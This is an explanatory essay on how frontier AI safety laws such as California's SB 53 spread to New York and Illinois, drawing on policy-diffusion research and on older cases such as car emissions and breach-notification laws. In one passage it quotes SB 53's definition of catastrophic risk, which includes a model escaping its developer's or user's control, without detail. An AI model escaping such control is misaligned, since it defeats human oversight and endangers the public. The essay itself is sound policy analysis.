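# How AI safety standards spread from early adopters, and what political framing has to do with it

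## What does it mean for an AI safety standard to be adopted in stages?

In September 2025, California enacted the first US state law specifically on the safety of the most capable AI models. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, and Illinois enacted its own in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law took much of its design from the other two and was the first to require independent safety audits.

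The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a fair example of such a law. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

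A *safety standard* is any rule or norm, binding or voluntary, on how AI developers assess, reduce and report the risks of their systems. Examples include California's SB 53 and a company's promise at an international summit. *Staged adoption* means that some jurisdictions or firms take up a standard first and others take it up later, or never. Studying only the successful bills would miss failed attempts, such as a 2026 Utah bill that was written by a Republican and had the same computing threshold as SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

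*Diffusion* is a stronger claim than staged adoption, because it means that one adopter's choice changed the likelihood that another would adopt. Similar laws in quick succession don't establish diffusion, since their drafters may have worked from a common source. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, traces the 10^26 figure to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. CSIS prefers the term "coevolution", since many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on the state bills and the European rules at the same time.

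The order of signing is also a poor guide to diffusion. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described the California measure as mirroring New York's. New York's later changes to its bill are better evidence. An earlier version covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, but the final version, as CSIS notes, uses California's test of developer revenue instead.

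A safety standard spreads *de jure* when other jurisdictions write a similar rule into their own law, and *de facto* when companies follow one jurisdiction's rule in places where no law requires it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described California and New York as setting de facto rules for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) makes the same claim for those two states and Illinois, reasoning that developers will run the same systems nationwide. The law firm's claim is plausible, but it is an inference from how companies sell their models, and two of the three laws had not yet taken effect when the firm made it.

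*Framing* means presenting an issue as a particular kind of problem, which makes some remedies and allies seem natural. SB 53 is named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and its opening findings argue that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". In a March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A legislator who thinks mainly about public trust and one who thinks mainly about burdens can reach opposite views of the same duty to publish a document.

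### Statutes, promises, codes and technical standards

The practical difference between one kind of standard and another is what happens to a company that ignores it.

A statute is legally binding. A large developer that breaks California's SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise. The main AI example is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 leading companies have signed, according to CSIS. No regulator can fine a company just for breaking the commitments. The company does risk its reputation, but how much that risk matters depends on whether anyone checks that it is keeping its promise.

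A code of practice sits between the two. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models four broadly worded duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models lists measures for meeting those duties. Signing the code is optional, but a company that declines still has to satisfy the Act some other way.

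A technical standard specifies how to do something in a consistent and checkable way, and usually comes from a dedicated standards body. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It is not binding by itself, but a law or contract can refer to it. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, but doesn't name any specific standards or practices.

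The same content can move from one form to another. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks a voluntary industry practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent and too limited to protect the public.

### Passing, enforcing, complying

"Adopted" can mean that a legislature has passed a standard, that the authorities apply it, or that companies behave differently because of it. The first can happen without the other two.

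At the start of December 2026, all three states had passed a law, but only California's SB 53 was in force, having taken effect on 1 January 2026. Eden, a lawyer writing for the firm BurgherGray, expects New York's law to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin only on 1 January 2028. The audit requirement that sets Illinois apart will therefore not apply until about eighteen months after the governor signed the law.

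Even after a law passes, its terms can change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that when New York's governor signed the act, its text did not yet include the revisions she had agreed with the bill's sponsors. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it.

Once a law is in force, officials still have to decide what it means in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment group under Scott Singer, lists some of what California has to settle: which companies the law should reach, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to sort incoming incident reports. Which companies it should reach is still unsettled. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI as tracking just three models above the 10^26 training-compute threshold in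 May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Companies often don't publish their training compute, so such a count depends on outside estimates and may well be too low, and enforcers will face the same difficulty.

Compliance is even harder to interpret, because SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow its own framework. The law lists ten topics that the framework has to address, from risk thresholds to the security of the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does), but the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. A developer that had a decent framework in 2024 could comply fully and change very little. The law would still have an effect, because abandoning the framework would now carry a penalty, but a before-and-after comparison of the company's conduct might not show it.

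Voluntary commitments have the opposite problem, in that many firms sign them but follow through unevenly. CSIS reports that a project tracking the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism. Outside watchdogs made both assessments, so the results partly measure what firms disclose rather than what they do.

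A law can therefore spread as a text alone. Ziosi and her co-authors credit SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York's governor signed less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois's governor signed about six months before California's first annual summary of safety incidents was due, so a record of results can hardly have persuaded either of them.

### Who makes these rules

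In the United States, most legislative activity on AI is in the states. A governor can veto a bill the legislature has passed, which makes the governor a *veto point*, a person or body whose refusal can stop a law. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill much stricter than SB 53, which he signed a year later. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Only a tiny share of those laws concern frontier safety.

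Congress could set one rule for the whole country but has not yet done so. The European Union set one for its member states with the AI Act of 2024. Its AI Office can apply the strictest duties even to a model below the Act's computing threshold.

National AI institutes test models and advise governments, while standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write the technical documents. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It used to be called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. CSIS sees these changes as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety.

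Very few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the same few developers take part in every negotiation and help write the rules that apply to them. Anthropic, for example, published a proposed transparency framework addressed to legislators while the state bills were under discussion.

### Preemption

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state law on the same matter. It rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find that preemption is implied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), they can do so when federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state rules, when nobody could obey both, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

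How much authority states lose depends on the kind of preemption. A federal ceiling stops them from setting stricter rules than the federal one. *Floor preemption* overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution limits than the federal standard but not looser ones.

California normally gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. If Congress set a seven-day limit as a floor for state rules, it would replace California's deadline but leave New York's stricter one in place. If the limit were a ceiling, it would replace both. Deadlines are easy to rank by strictness, but someone would also have to rank an Illinois audit against a federal inspection of a different design, and it is much less obvious how to do that.

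Both kinds have figured in the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act. The July 2026 version barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targeted. In November, Trahan released an outline that switched to a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

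States can also preempt local rules. California's SB 53 overrides any rule a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### What there is to explain

The sequence from California to Illinois raises three questions that require different evidence. The first is how a standard spreads from one jurisdiction or firm to the next, and how to distinguish that from several places having the same idea independently. The second is what drives adoption besides technical merit, whether the party in power, the veto points a bill must clear, or its sponsors' framing. The third is how partial adoption affects later adoption.

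People who work on these laws disagree most openly about the last stage. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 panel where Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill, called the states "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that counted the bills, warned that differing state requirements would burden companies operating nationwide, especially smaller ones, and asked for a single national approach. On both accounts, the early state laws strengthen the case for a federal law, but there is disagreement over whether that law would preserve the state laws or override them.

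## How does one jurisdiction's rule change what others do?

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", describing one way a law can spread. Legislators watch how a policy works elsewhere and adopt it if it does well. Political scientists call this *learning*, and they usually study it alongside three other mechanisms. In *competition*, a government acts or holds back because its neighbours' choices could help or hurt its economy. In *imitation*, it copies a government it wants to resemble. In *coercion*, a more powerful government pressures it or restricts what it can do.

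A legislature that learns from other jurisdictions tends to copy laws that work, while one that imitates them may copy a law that doesn't suit it.

### Telling the four mechanisms apart

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to distinguish the four mechanisms using local smoking laws. They followed the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or limited young people's access to tobacco. For each mechanism, they looked for a pattern that the others would be less likely to produce.

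If cities learn from each other, a city should be more likely to adopt a law when more people elsewhere in its state already live under one, because it has more experience to draw on. Each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of the state's population covered was associated with 49% higher odds of adoption. That share measures only the opportunity to learn. Shipan and Volden defended using it as a proxy for learning because cities rarely repealed these laws and public health research had found them effective, but no one can yet say either about frontier AI laws.

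Jurisdictions that compete with each other may hesitate to adopt a rule first. A city that restricts smoking in restaurants may lose diners to the next town, so it should hold back while nearby cities have no such law. A city with three neighbours of its own size within ten miles, none of which had the law, had 14% lower odds of adopting it than a city with no near neighbours. With AI, the equivalent fear is that a developer will move its offices and investment elsewhere, and a sign of competition would be a state waiting until rival technology states have acted.

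A city that imitates should follow a larger neighbour quickly, since it isn't waiting for results. Cities were about three times as likely to adopt once the nearest larger city had done so. But the estimated effect fell by more than half when Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms together, mainly because much of what had looked like imitation was learning. The effect also faded with time. When they measured the larger city's choice two years earlier, it fell further, by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

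Higher levels of government can coerce lower ones into adopting a rule or keep them from adopting one. Congress got states to raise the drinking age by threatening their highway funds. In the other direction, a state smoking law cut the odds that a city would pass its own by 26%, and a state law that preempted local rules cut them by 94%. But the prospect of preemption can briefly increase local adoption. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which gave localities three months to act before its preemption law barred new local rules. Localities passed 89 new regulations in those three months, compared with 16 in all the years before.

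Some researchers leave coercion off the list. Gilardi (2016) describes a consensus on three broad mechanisms: learning, competition and emulation (imitation).

The AI cases are hard to sort even with four categories. New York and Illinois can't have learned whether SB 53 reduces risk, because it has no results yet. But they could have learned which provisions a governor would sign and how hard the industry would fight. Shipan and Volden point out that this kind of information is available as soon as a law passes. A state that quickly follows California might therefore be imitating it or learning from its politics, and we can't tell which from the timing alone.

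### When a company applies one jurisdiction's rule everywhere

De facto spread doesn't require a second legislature to act. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a study of the EU's draft AI Act, explains it as a choice that a company makes in two steps.

The company first decides whether to stay in the strict market, and it stays if its profit there exceeds the cost of complying. It then decides what to sell everywhere else. Applying the strict rule in other markets may raise its running costs and lose it some customers, while keeping a separate version means building and maintaining two products. The company applies the rule everywhere if that costs less than running two versions. The one-time cost of making the product compliant doesn't affect this second decision, because the company has already paid it to stay in the strict market.

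The invented figures below show how the same company could respond differently to two rules.

| Invented figures, in $ million a year | Rule on how a model is trained | Rule requiring an on-screen label |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the strict market before the rule | 400 | 400 |
| Cost of complying there | 70 | 5 |
| Cost of applying the rule in all other markets | 50 | 12 |
| Cost of keeping a separate version for those markets | 90 | 2 |
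| Cheapest choice | Comply everywhere | Comply in the strict market only |

The company stays in the strict market in both cases because the market brings in $400 million, more than the cost of complying with either the training rule ($70 million) or the label rule ($5 million). The training rule spreads because extending it to other markets costs $50 million, while a second model would cost $90 million. The label doesn't spread because the company can switch it off by country for only $2 million. A rule spreads when extending it costs less than maintaining a separate version, so an expensive rule can spread further than a cheap one. But if the strict market brought in only $60 million, the company would leave rather than follow the training rule, and the rule would change nothing elsewhere.

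The model assumes that a product that meets the strict rule also meets everyone else's. If two jurisdictions impose incompatible rules, no single version can meet both. The model also covers only companies that go beyond what the law requires of them. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely for several things, including EU laws that apply by their own terms to companies abroad. A foreign company that obeys such a law is doing what the law requires, so the model doesn't cover it.

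### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world through market forces alone if five conditions hold:

- It has a large domestic market, so companies can't afford to leave.
- It has the regulatory capacity to write rules and enforce them.
- It chooses strict rules, so that a company complying with them will usually satisfy laxer rules as well.
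- It regulates inelastic targets, meaning ones that won't move away to escape the rule. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can leave.
- The company's product or conduct is non-divisible, meaning that it isn't legally, technically or economically feasible to keep different standards in different markets.

The first three conditions depend mostly on the jurisdiction, so they hold or fail in much the same way for a trained model and for a feature of a product built on it. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU has at least 15% of the world AI market, which they thought was enough to keep most companies there. Strictness is more open to dispute. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, argues that the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so its Act may not be stricter than what other countries adopt. Inelasticity also looks similar for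 models and product features, because chatbot users won't move to another country to get a different version.

AI rules differ in divisibility, meaning whether a company can comply in one market without changing its product elsewhere. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and sells access to it around the world. If a rule affects the training itself, such as the data used, complying in one market alone would take a second training run. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" because the two versions split early in development. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine is a surface-level change that a company can make in one country alone. Siegmann and Anderljung expected rules requiring such notices to have only a weak effect abroad, unless customers came to see the notices as a mark of quality. They thought an effect abroad was likely for rules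 on some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether compliance required early forking.

A trained model is only partly non-divisible, because filters on dangerous requests, age checks and release dates sit outside the model, and a company can set them country by country. A rule about "the model" may really be about one of these.

Many of the duties in SB 53 fit neither category, because they apply to the company's documents and procedures. Once a developer has published its safety framework online for California, people everywhere can read it at no extra cost to the company. But if the company breaks its framework, only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, so a state like Ohio gets the information without the power to enforce it.

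De facto spread can lead to de jure spread. According to Bradford, companies that already follow the strict rule lobby their own governments to adopt it so that their domestic competitors bear the same cost. Siegmann and Anderljung consider this route common for US and Californian rules, with car-emission standards the best-known case. For EU rules, however, they found only one demonstrated example, a voluntary scheme for environmental management. The lobbying step is therefore much less certain than the commercial one, and companies that dislike a rule can just as easily lobby against it.

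### How one missing adopter can stop the spread

The mechanisms so far describe how one adopter affects another. How a rule spreads through a whole group also depends on how willing each member is to adopt it early. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in 1978 by giving each person in a crowd a different threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does.

Ten imaginary jurisdictions, A to J, are deciding whether to adopt a safety standard. A will adopt it whatever the others do, so its threshold is zero. B will adopt once one other has, C once two have, and so on up to J, which waits for nine. A's adoption leads B to adopt, those two lead C to adopt, and so on until all ten have adopted.

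If B's governor vetoes every such bill, A still adopts, but no other jurisdiction does, because C is waiting for two adopters and there is only one. The total drops from ten to one, although nine of the ten jurisdictions are as willing as before. If the veto came in F instead, five jurisdictions would adopt.

Eight of the other nine jurisdictions would have adopted the standard if B had, but someone who saw only the result would probably conclude that A was eccentric and that none of the nine were interested. The number of adopters is therefore a poor measure of how much support a standard has. A veto does the most damage where no other jurisdiction is ready to take the place of the one that was blocked. If two of the ten had a threshold of one, with the rest following in sequence, losing either would not have stopped the others.

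How far real governments behave like this is uncertain. Shipan and Volden's finding that cities hesitate until their neighbours act fits this pattern, but they estimated a gradual change in the odds of adoption rather than a sudden change at a certain number. Legislators also care about who has adopted, not just how many. A Republican legislature might give more weight to one law in Utah than to three in Democratic states, in which case the failure of the Utah bill could have prevented adoptions in other states too. That is a guess, since nobody can observe a state's threshold before it acts.

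The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that when great powers back rival standards, each recruits allied countries until one side reaches a tipping point and the other has to switch. Bradford replies that where her five conditions hold, this contest never happens, because companies have already adopted the stricter rule.

### Why an early law can make later ones less likely

In a cascade, each adoption makes the next one easier. An early law can also reduce the need for others.

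If every frontier developer does enough business in California for SB 53 to bind it, people in every other state get the published frameworks, and whatever safety comes with them, without their own legislators doing anything. Economists call this *free-riding*, or benefiting from something others provide without contributing to it.

Suppose a safety law would be worth 10 units to a state if no other state had one, and the burden of legislative effort, enforcement staff and disputes with industry would be 3 units. If California's law already delivers 8 of the 10, a copy would add only 2, which is less than the burden, so the state is better off not passing one. A law that went further, perhaps by requiring outside audits, might add 6 and be worth passing. If states free-ride in this way, we should see few exact copies, and later laws should add something the first one lacks. The Illinois audit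 requirement fits that prediction, although one provision in one state is weak evidence, and Illinois legislators may have wanted audits for other reasons.

Shipan and Volden come closest to measuring how one jurisdiction's rule affects another's. They found that a state smoking law cut the odds of a local law by 26%, which they classify as coercion. But a state law without a preemption clause leaves cities free to act, so the drop could just as well mean that cities saw little point in repeating the state's law. The comparison with AI is loose, because a state smoking law protects a city's residents directly and gives them someone to complain to, whereas Illinois residents depend on California officials to enforce a California law.

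Whether the first law encourages or discourages the next depends on what a legislature wants from a law of its own. If it wants safer models, California's law may already provide most of the benefit it could get. If its members want credit with their voters, or their own regulator and incident reports, California's law doesn't provide those, but it does give them a text to copy and some evidence that the industry can operate under it. A rule that companies already follow is also easier to adopt, though there is less need to adopt it.

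### How researchers estimate diffusion

Most statistical work on diffusion uses a method called event history analysis. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, brought it to the study of state policy. Earlier researchers had tended to explain a state's choice either by its own politics and economy or by its neighbours' choices. Berry and Berry put both into one equation:

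P(i, t) = Φ(b₀ + b₁·FISCAL + b₂·PARTY + b₃·ELECT1 + b₄·ELECT2 + b₅·INCOME + b₆·RELIGION + b₇·NEIGHBORS)

P(i, t) is the probability that state *i* adopts a lottery in year *t*, given that it hasn't adopted one already. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns whatever is inside the brackets into a number between 0 and 1. Each *b* is a weight that the researchers estimate from the data, and b₀ sets the baseline. The other terms describe the state:

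- FISCAL is the state's revenue minus its spending, as a share of spending, in the previous year.
- PARTY is 1 if one party controls the governorship and both legislative chambers, and 0 otherwise.
- ELECT1 is 1 in a year when the state elects a governor. ELECT2 is 1 in years that are neither an election year nor the year after one.
- INCOME is income per person in the previous year, adjusted for inflation.
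- RELIGION is the share of the population belonging to fundamentalist churches, which tend to oppose gambling.
- NEIGHBORS is the number of bordering states that already have a lottery.

The data contain one row for each state in each year from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first modern lottery, to 1986. A state drops out after it adopts a lottery, because it can't adopt twice. The states still in the data in a given year are called the *risk set*. About 3% of the rows record an adoption.

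The coefficient b₇ estimates diffusion. If it stays above zero after the other terms account for the state's own circumstances, neighbours' choices seem to matter. Berry and Berry found that they did, and that they made the most difference to states that already had their own reasons to act. For a typical state in an election year, the predicted chance of adopting a lottery rose from 1.3% with no lottery states on its borders to 23.4% with six. In the year after an election, the same change raised it from 0.1% to only 6.5%.

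We can't tell from the estimate which mechanism was at work. A neighbour's lottery gives legislators information and political cover, and it also draws ticket buyers from across the border. Lutter's later study, *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964*, which runs to 2007, attributes the spread partly to regional competition and partly to lotteries becoming socially legitimate. Gilardi (2010) described this as a general weakness of the field, where the evidence usually can't distinguish convincingly between mechanisms.

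The equation would run into two further problems with frontier AI laws. California, New York and Illinois don't border one another, so NEIGHBORS would be zero for all three and the model would find no diffusion. A researcher would need a different measure of influence, such as the number of earlier adopters anywhere in the country. Three adoptions would also give the researcher very little to estimate from, compared with the 27 that Berry and Berry had.

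### What can pass for diffusion

Even with plenty of data, other causes can produce the same pattern.

A *common shock* is an event that affects many jurisdictions at once, such as a serious AI incident. Imagine fifty states that ignore one another. In a quiet year, each has a 2% chance of passing a safety law, so about one does. An incident then raises the chance to 20% a year for two years, and about ten states adopt in the first year and eight in the second. A researcher who left out the incident might well conclude that the early states had persuaded the later ones.

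The standard remedy is to add a separate term for each year, as Shipan and Volden did, which absorbs anything that affects every state equally. That works for smoking laws because a city's neighbours differ from place to place. With AI laws, it could also absorb the effect the researcher wants to measure, because the number of earlier adopters nationwide is the same for every state still in the risk set in a given year. The researcher then can't separate the influence of that number from that of anything else that happened nationally that year.

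*Shared advisers* cause a different problem. If one advocacy group helps to draft bills in two states, the texts will match even if neither legislature knows about the other. This is why CSIS preferred to speak of coevolution. The first state's law affected the second state only if that state would have acted differently had the first bill failed. If the group would have brought its draft there anyway, the first law made no difference.

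*Shared vocabulary* can make it look as if one law influenced another when both took their wording from the same source. Almada notes that the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Another country whose law has a similar definition may also have taken it from the OECD. Siegmann and Anderljung add that countries may have similar rules because they are responding to the same regulatory need.

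*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. The study used 8,368 records covering 72 countries and checked which of 23 kinds of information each list had a field for. The lists shared a core of basic descriptions, but those set up within two years of each other were not significantly more alike than the rest, and lists did not clearly cluster by region. Das and Guha suggest that resemblances could come from similar administrative problems, widely circulated norms, or the small number of categories available for describing AI. The study covers registers, not safety laws, and similarity in the fields of a form is a fairly coarse measure.

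They argue that researchers can identify a diffusion mechanism only with evidence of a relationship between adopters, such as direct borrowing of a template, technical assistance, or policymakers' own accounts of their choices. New York's switch to California's revenue test is such evidence, since it is hard to explain as coincidence. It shows that California influenced the content of New York's law, but it is harder to say whether New York would have had a law at all without California.

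## What happened to earlier standards that were adopted piecemeal?

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell from the AI laws where piecemeal adoption leads. Four older standards have been around long enough to judge: California's car-emission rules, US data-breach laws, the voluntary environmental standard ISO 14001, and the EU's data-protection law. All four spread widely, but they seldom led to a single rule for everyone.

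### Car emissions

In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, with an exemption for California. California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency to waive the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Only states that had their own standards before 30 March 1966 are eligible, and the Congressional Record (2025) confirms that California was the only one. California's rules must be at least as protective overall as the federal ones.

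In 1977, Congress let other states adopt California's vehicle emission standards through Section 177 of the Clean Air Act. The Congressional Research Service dates the provision to 1990, when Congress amended it. These states can follow the federal standards or California's but can't write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

Permission alone didn't lead many states to adopt California's vehicle standards. *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (California Air Resources Board, 2022) lists New York as the first, starting with 1993 models, about fifteen years after Congress allowed it. Massachusetts followed with 1995 models and Vermont with 2000 models. By 2024, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards, according to the Congressional Research Service. California estimated that it and these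 states accounted for more than 40% of new car and light-truck registrations in 2023. California alone makes up about 11% of the market, so adoption by other states nearly quadrupled the reach of its rules.

States didn't always copy all of California's car standards. Pennsylvania adopted the pollution limits but not the requirement to sell zero-emission vehicles. When California required all new cars to be electric by 2035, Ratchet+Wrench's *13 States and D.C. Remain Committed to California Emission Standards* counted 13 states still following California, including Maine and Connecticut, where the rule faced opposition. Nevada and Minnesota had followed the earlier standards but hadn't adopted this one.

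For a while, the state rules helped lead to a national one. California passed the first US law on greenhouse gases from cars in 2002, and several other states adopted the standards it wrote under that law. *State and Local Policy Database*, maintained by the energy-efficiency group ACEEE, records that the federal government adopted stricter national standards in April 2010 and that California then aligned its own with them. A new president had taken office in the meantime, so the states' example was not the only cause.

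The waiver system also made the arrangement easy to undo. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it strike down recent agency rules by a simple majority, to cancel three of California's waivers. These covered the phase-out of new petrol cars, a requirement to sell more zero-emission trucks, and new limits on nitrogen oxides (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). California and ten other states sued on the day President Trump signed the resolutions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) called the resolutions the most significant challenge ever to California's special authority.

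Other states may copy only the California rules that have a waiver, so cancelling a waiver also removes the legal basis for every copy. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 for review under the same act. That summer, California was still revising the emergency regulations it had written to fill the gap, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *CARB updating emergency emission regulations* (2026).

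The frontier AI laws are less vulnerable in this respect because New York's and Illinois's would survive if California repealed SB 53, although a single federal statute could still override all three.

### How the emission standards crossed borders

Other countries adopted similar limits too, which no waiver or federal law explains. The political scientist David Vogel proposed that trade was the cause, and called this the *California effect*. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling in California, then lobbied their own governments for the same rule, which is the step Bradford describes.

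In *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, Saikawa (2013) tested this idea with data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. Only the United States and Japan had adopted comprehensive emission standards by 1976. The number rose to 46 countries by 2000 and 67 by 2009, more than half of them developing countries, and none had withdrawn its standards.

Saikawa used a version of the event history method that Berry and Berry had applied to lotteries. The main variable was the share of a country's car exports that went to countries with standards. The estimates imply that a country sending all its car exports to countries with standards had about six times the odds of adopting in a given year as one sending none. The 95% range is wide, from roughly 1.5 to 24 times. Neither foreign aid nor local pollution, which Saikawa approximated with carbon dioxide from transport, made a measurable difference.

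Adopters also seem to have gained commercially. Exports were about twice as high when both countries had standards as when only the exporter did. Saikawa reports a gain of 120%, but the published coefficients give about 98%. For lower-middle-income countries, whether the importer also had standards made no significant difference.

Export pressure doesn't explain every case. Saikawa had presented China as a good example of such pressure, but Saikawa and Urpelainen later pointed out in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer* that China adopted standards even though its manufacturers couldn't compete abroad. They argue that some developing countries used the rules to make foreign carmakers bring in newer technology. In their data, foreign investment in the car industry strongly raised the probability of adoption.

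Countries adopted different versions of car emissions standards. Germany and Britain, which exported many cars, proposed that Europe adopt the US standards. France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed the proposal, and Europe wrote more moderate rules instead. Later adopters could choose between American, Japanese and European versions, and China chose the European one in 2000. All three required a catalytic converter, so the main improvement spread even though the rules differed.

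Only a handful of countries have a frontier AI developer, so the lobbying step would often be missing. There is also no agreed measure of how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, whereas regulators can measure exhaust in grams per kilometre.

Delay would also matter more for AI than it did for cars. The United States set its emission limits in 1970 but postponed them until 1983 because the technology wasn't ready, while Japan had its own in force by 1978. Cars were still recognisably the same product after that delay, but an AI rule that took thirteen years to come into force would apply to systems its drafters had never seen.

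### Data-breach notification

In 2002, California also passed the first state law requiring businesses to tell people when someone had acquired their unencrypted personal data. The law took effect in July 2003. Alabama was the last state to follow, in 2018. Federal rules cover some sectors, such as health care, but Congress has never passed a general breach-notification law.

Most states that copied California's notification law did so after a scandal that the law had helped to expose. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had obtained personal records from it. The company first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. It notified roughly 110,000 people elsewhere after officials in other states objected. By the end of 2006, more than half the states had passed notification laws.

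Legislators in every state saw the same scandal, so the rush of new laws doesn't by itself prove that states were following California. But without California's law, ChoicePoint might not have told anyone, and legislators would have had no scandal to respond to. In this way, a disclosure law can create the evidence that persuades others to adopt it.

The ChoicePoint letters also showed other states that their residents lacked this protection. Those residents couldn't rely on California's law, because a company could comply with it by writing only to Californians. By contrast, people in every state can read the frameworks that developers publish under SB 53. SB 53's incident reports are less likely to set off a wave of laws, because they go to a state office that publishes an annual summary, while the ChoicePoint letters went directly to thousands of homes.

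The lack of a federal breach notification law counts against the expectation that a patchwork of state laws will force Congress to act. Companies operating nationwide had good reason to want one rule, and members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills. Those bills ran into disputes over whether federal law should override stricter state laws, and meanwhile the remaining states passed their own. Companies could probably live with the result because tailoring a letter to each state is tedious but fairly cheap. Retraining a model for each state would be expensive, so conflicting rules on training would put more pressure on Congress than the breach laws did.

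### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 spread without any legislature having to adopt it. The International Organization for Standardization launched it in 1996 as a voluntary standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. A certified site must set measurable targets, put a senior manager in charge, train its staff, and pass an outside audit every year. The company chooses its own targets, much as a developer chooses the thresholds in its safety framework under SB 53.

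Certification can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. Even so, companies had certified more than 220,000 sites in over 150 countries by the end of 2009. Much of the pressure to certify came from large customers such as General Motors, Ford and BMW, which required certification from their overseas suppliers.

Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years. They found that trade encouraged companies to adopt the standard if it was already common in their country's main export markets. Berliner and Prakash later examined 129 countries from 1997 to 2009 in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013), and they give an effect size. For each country *i*, they calculated:

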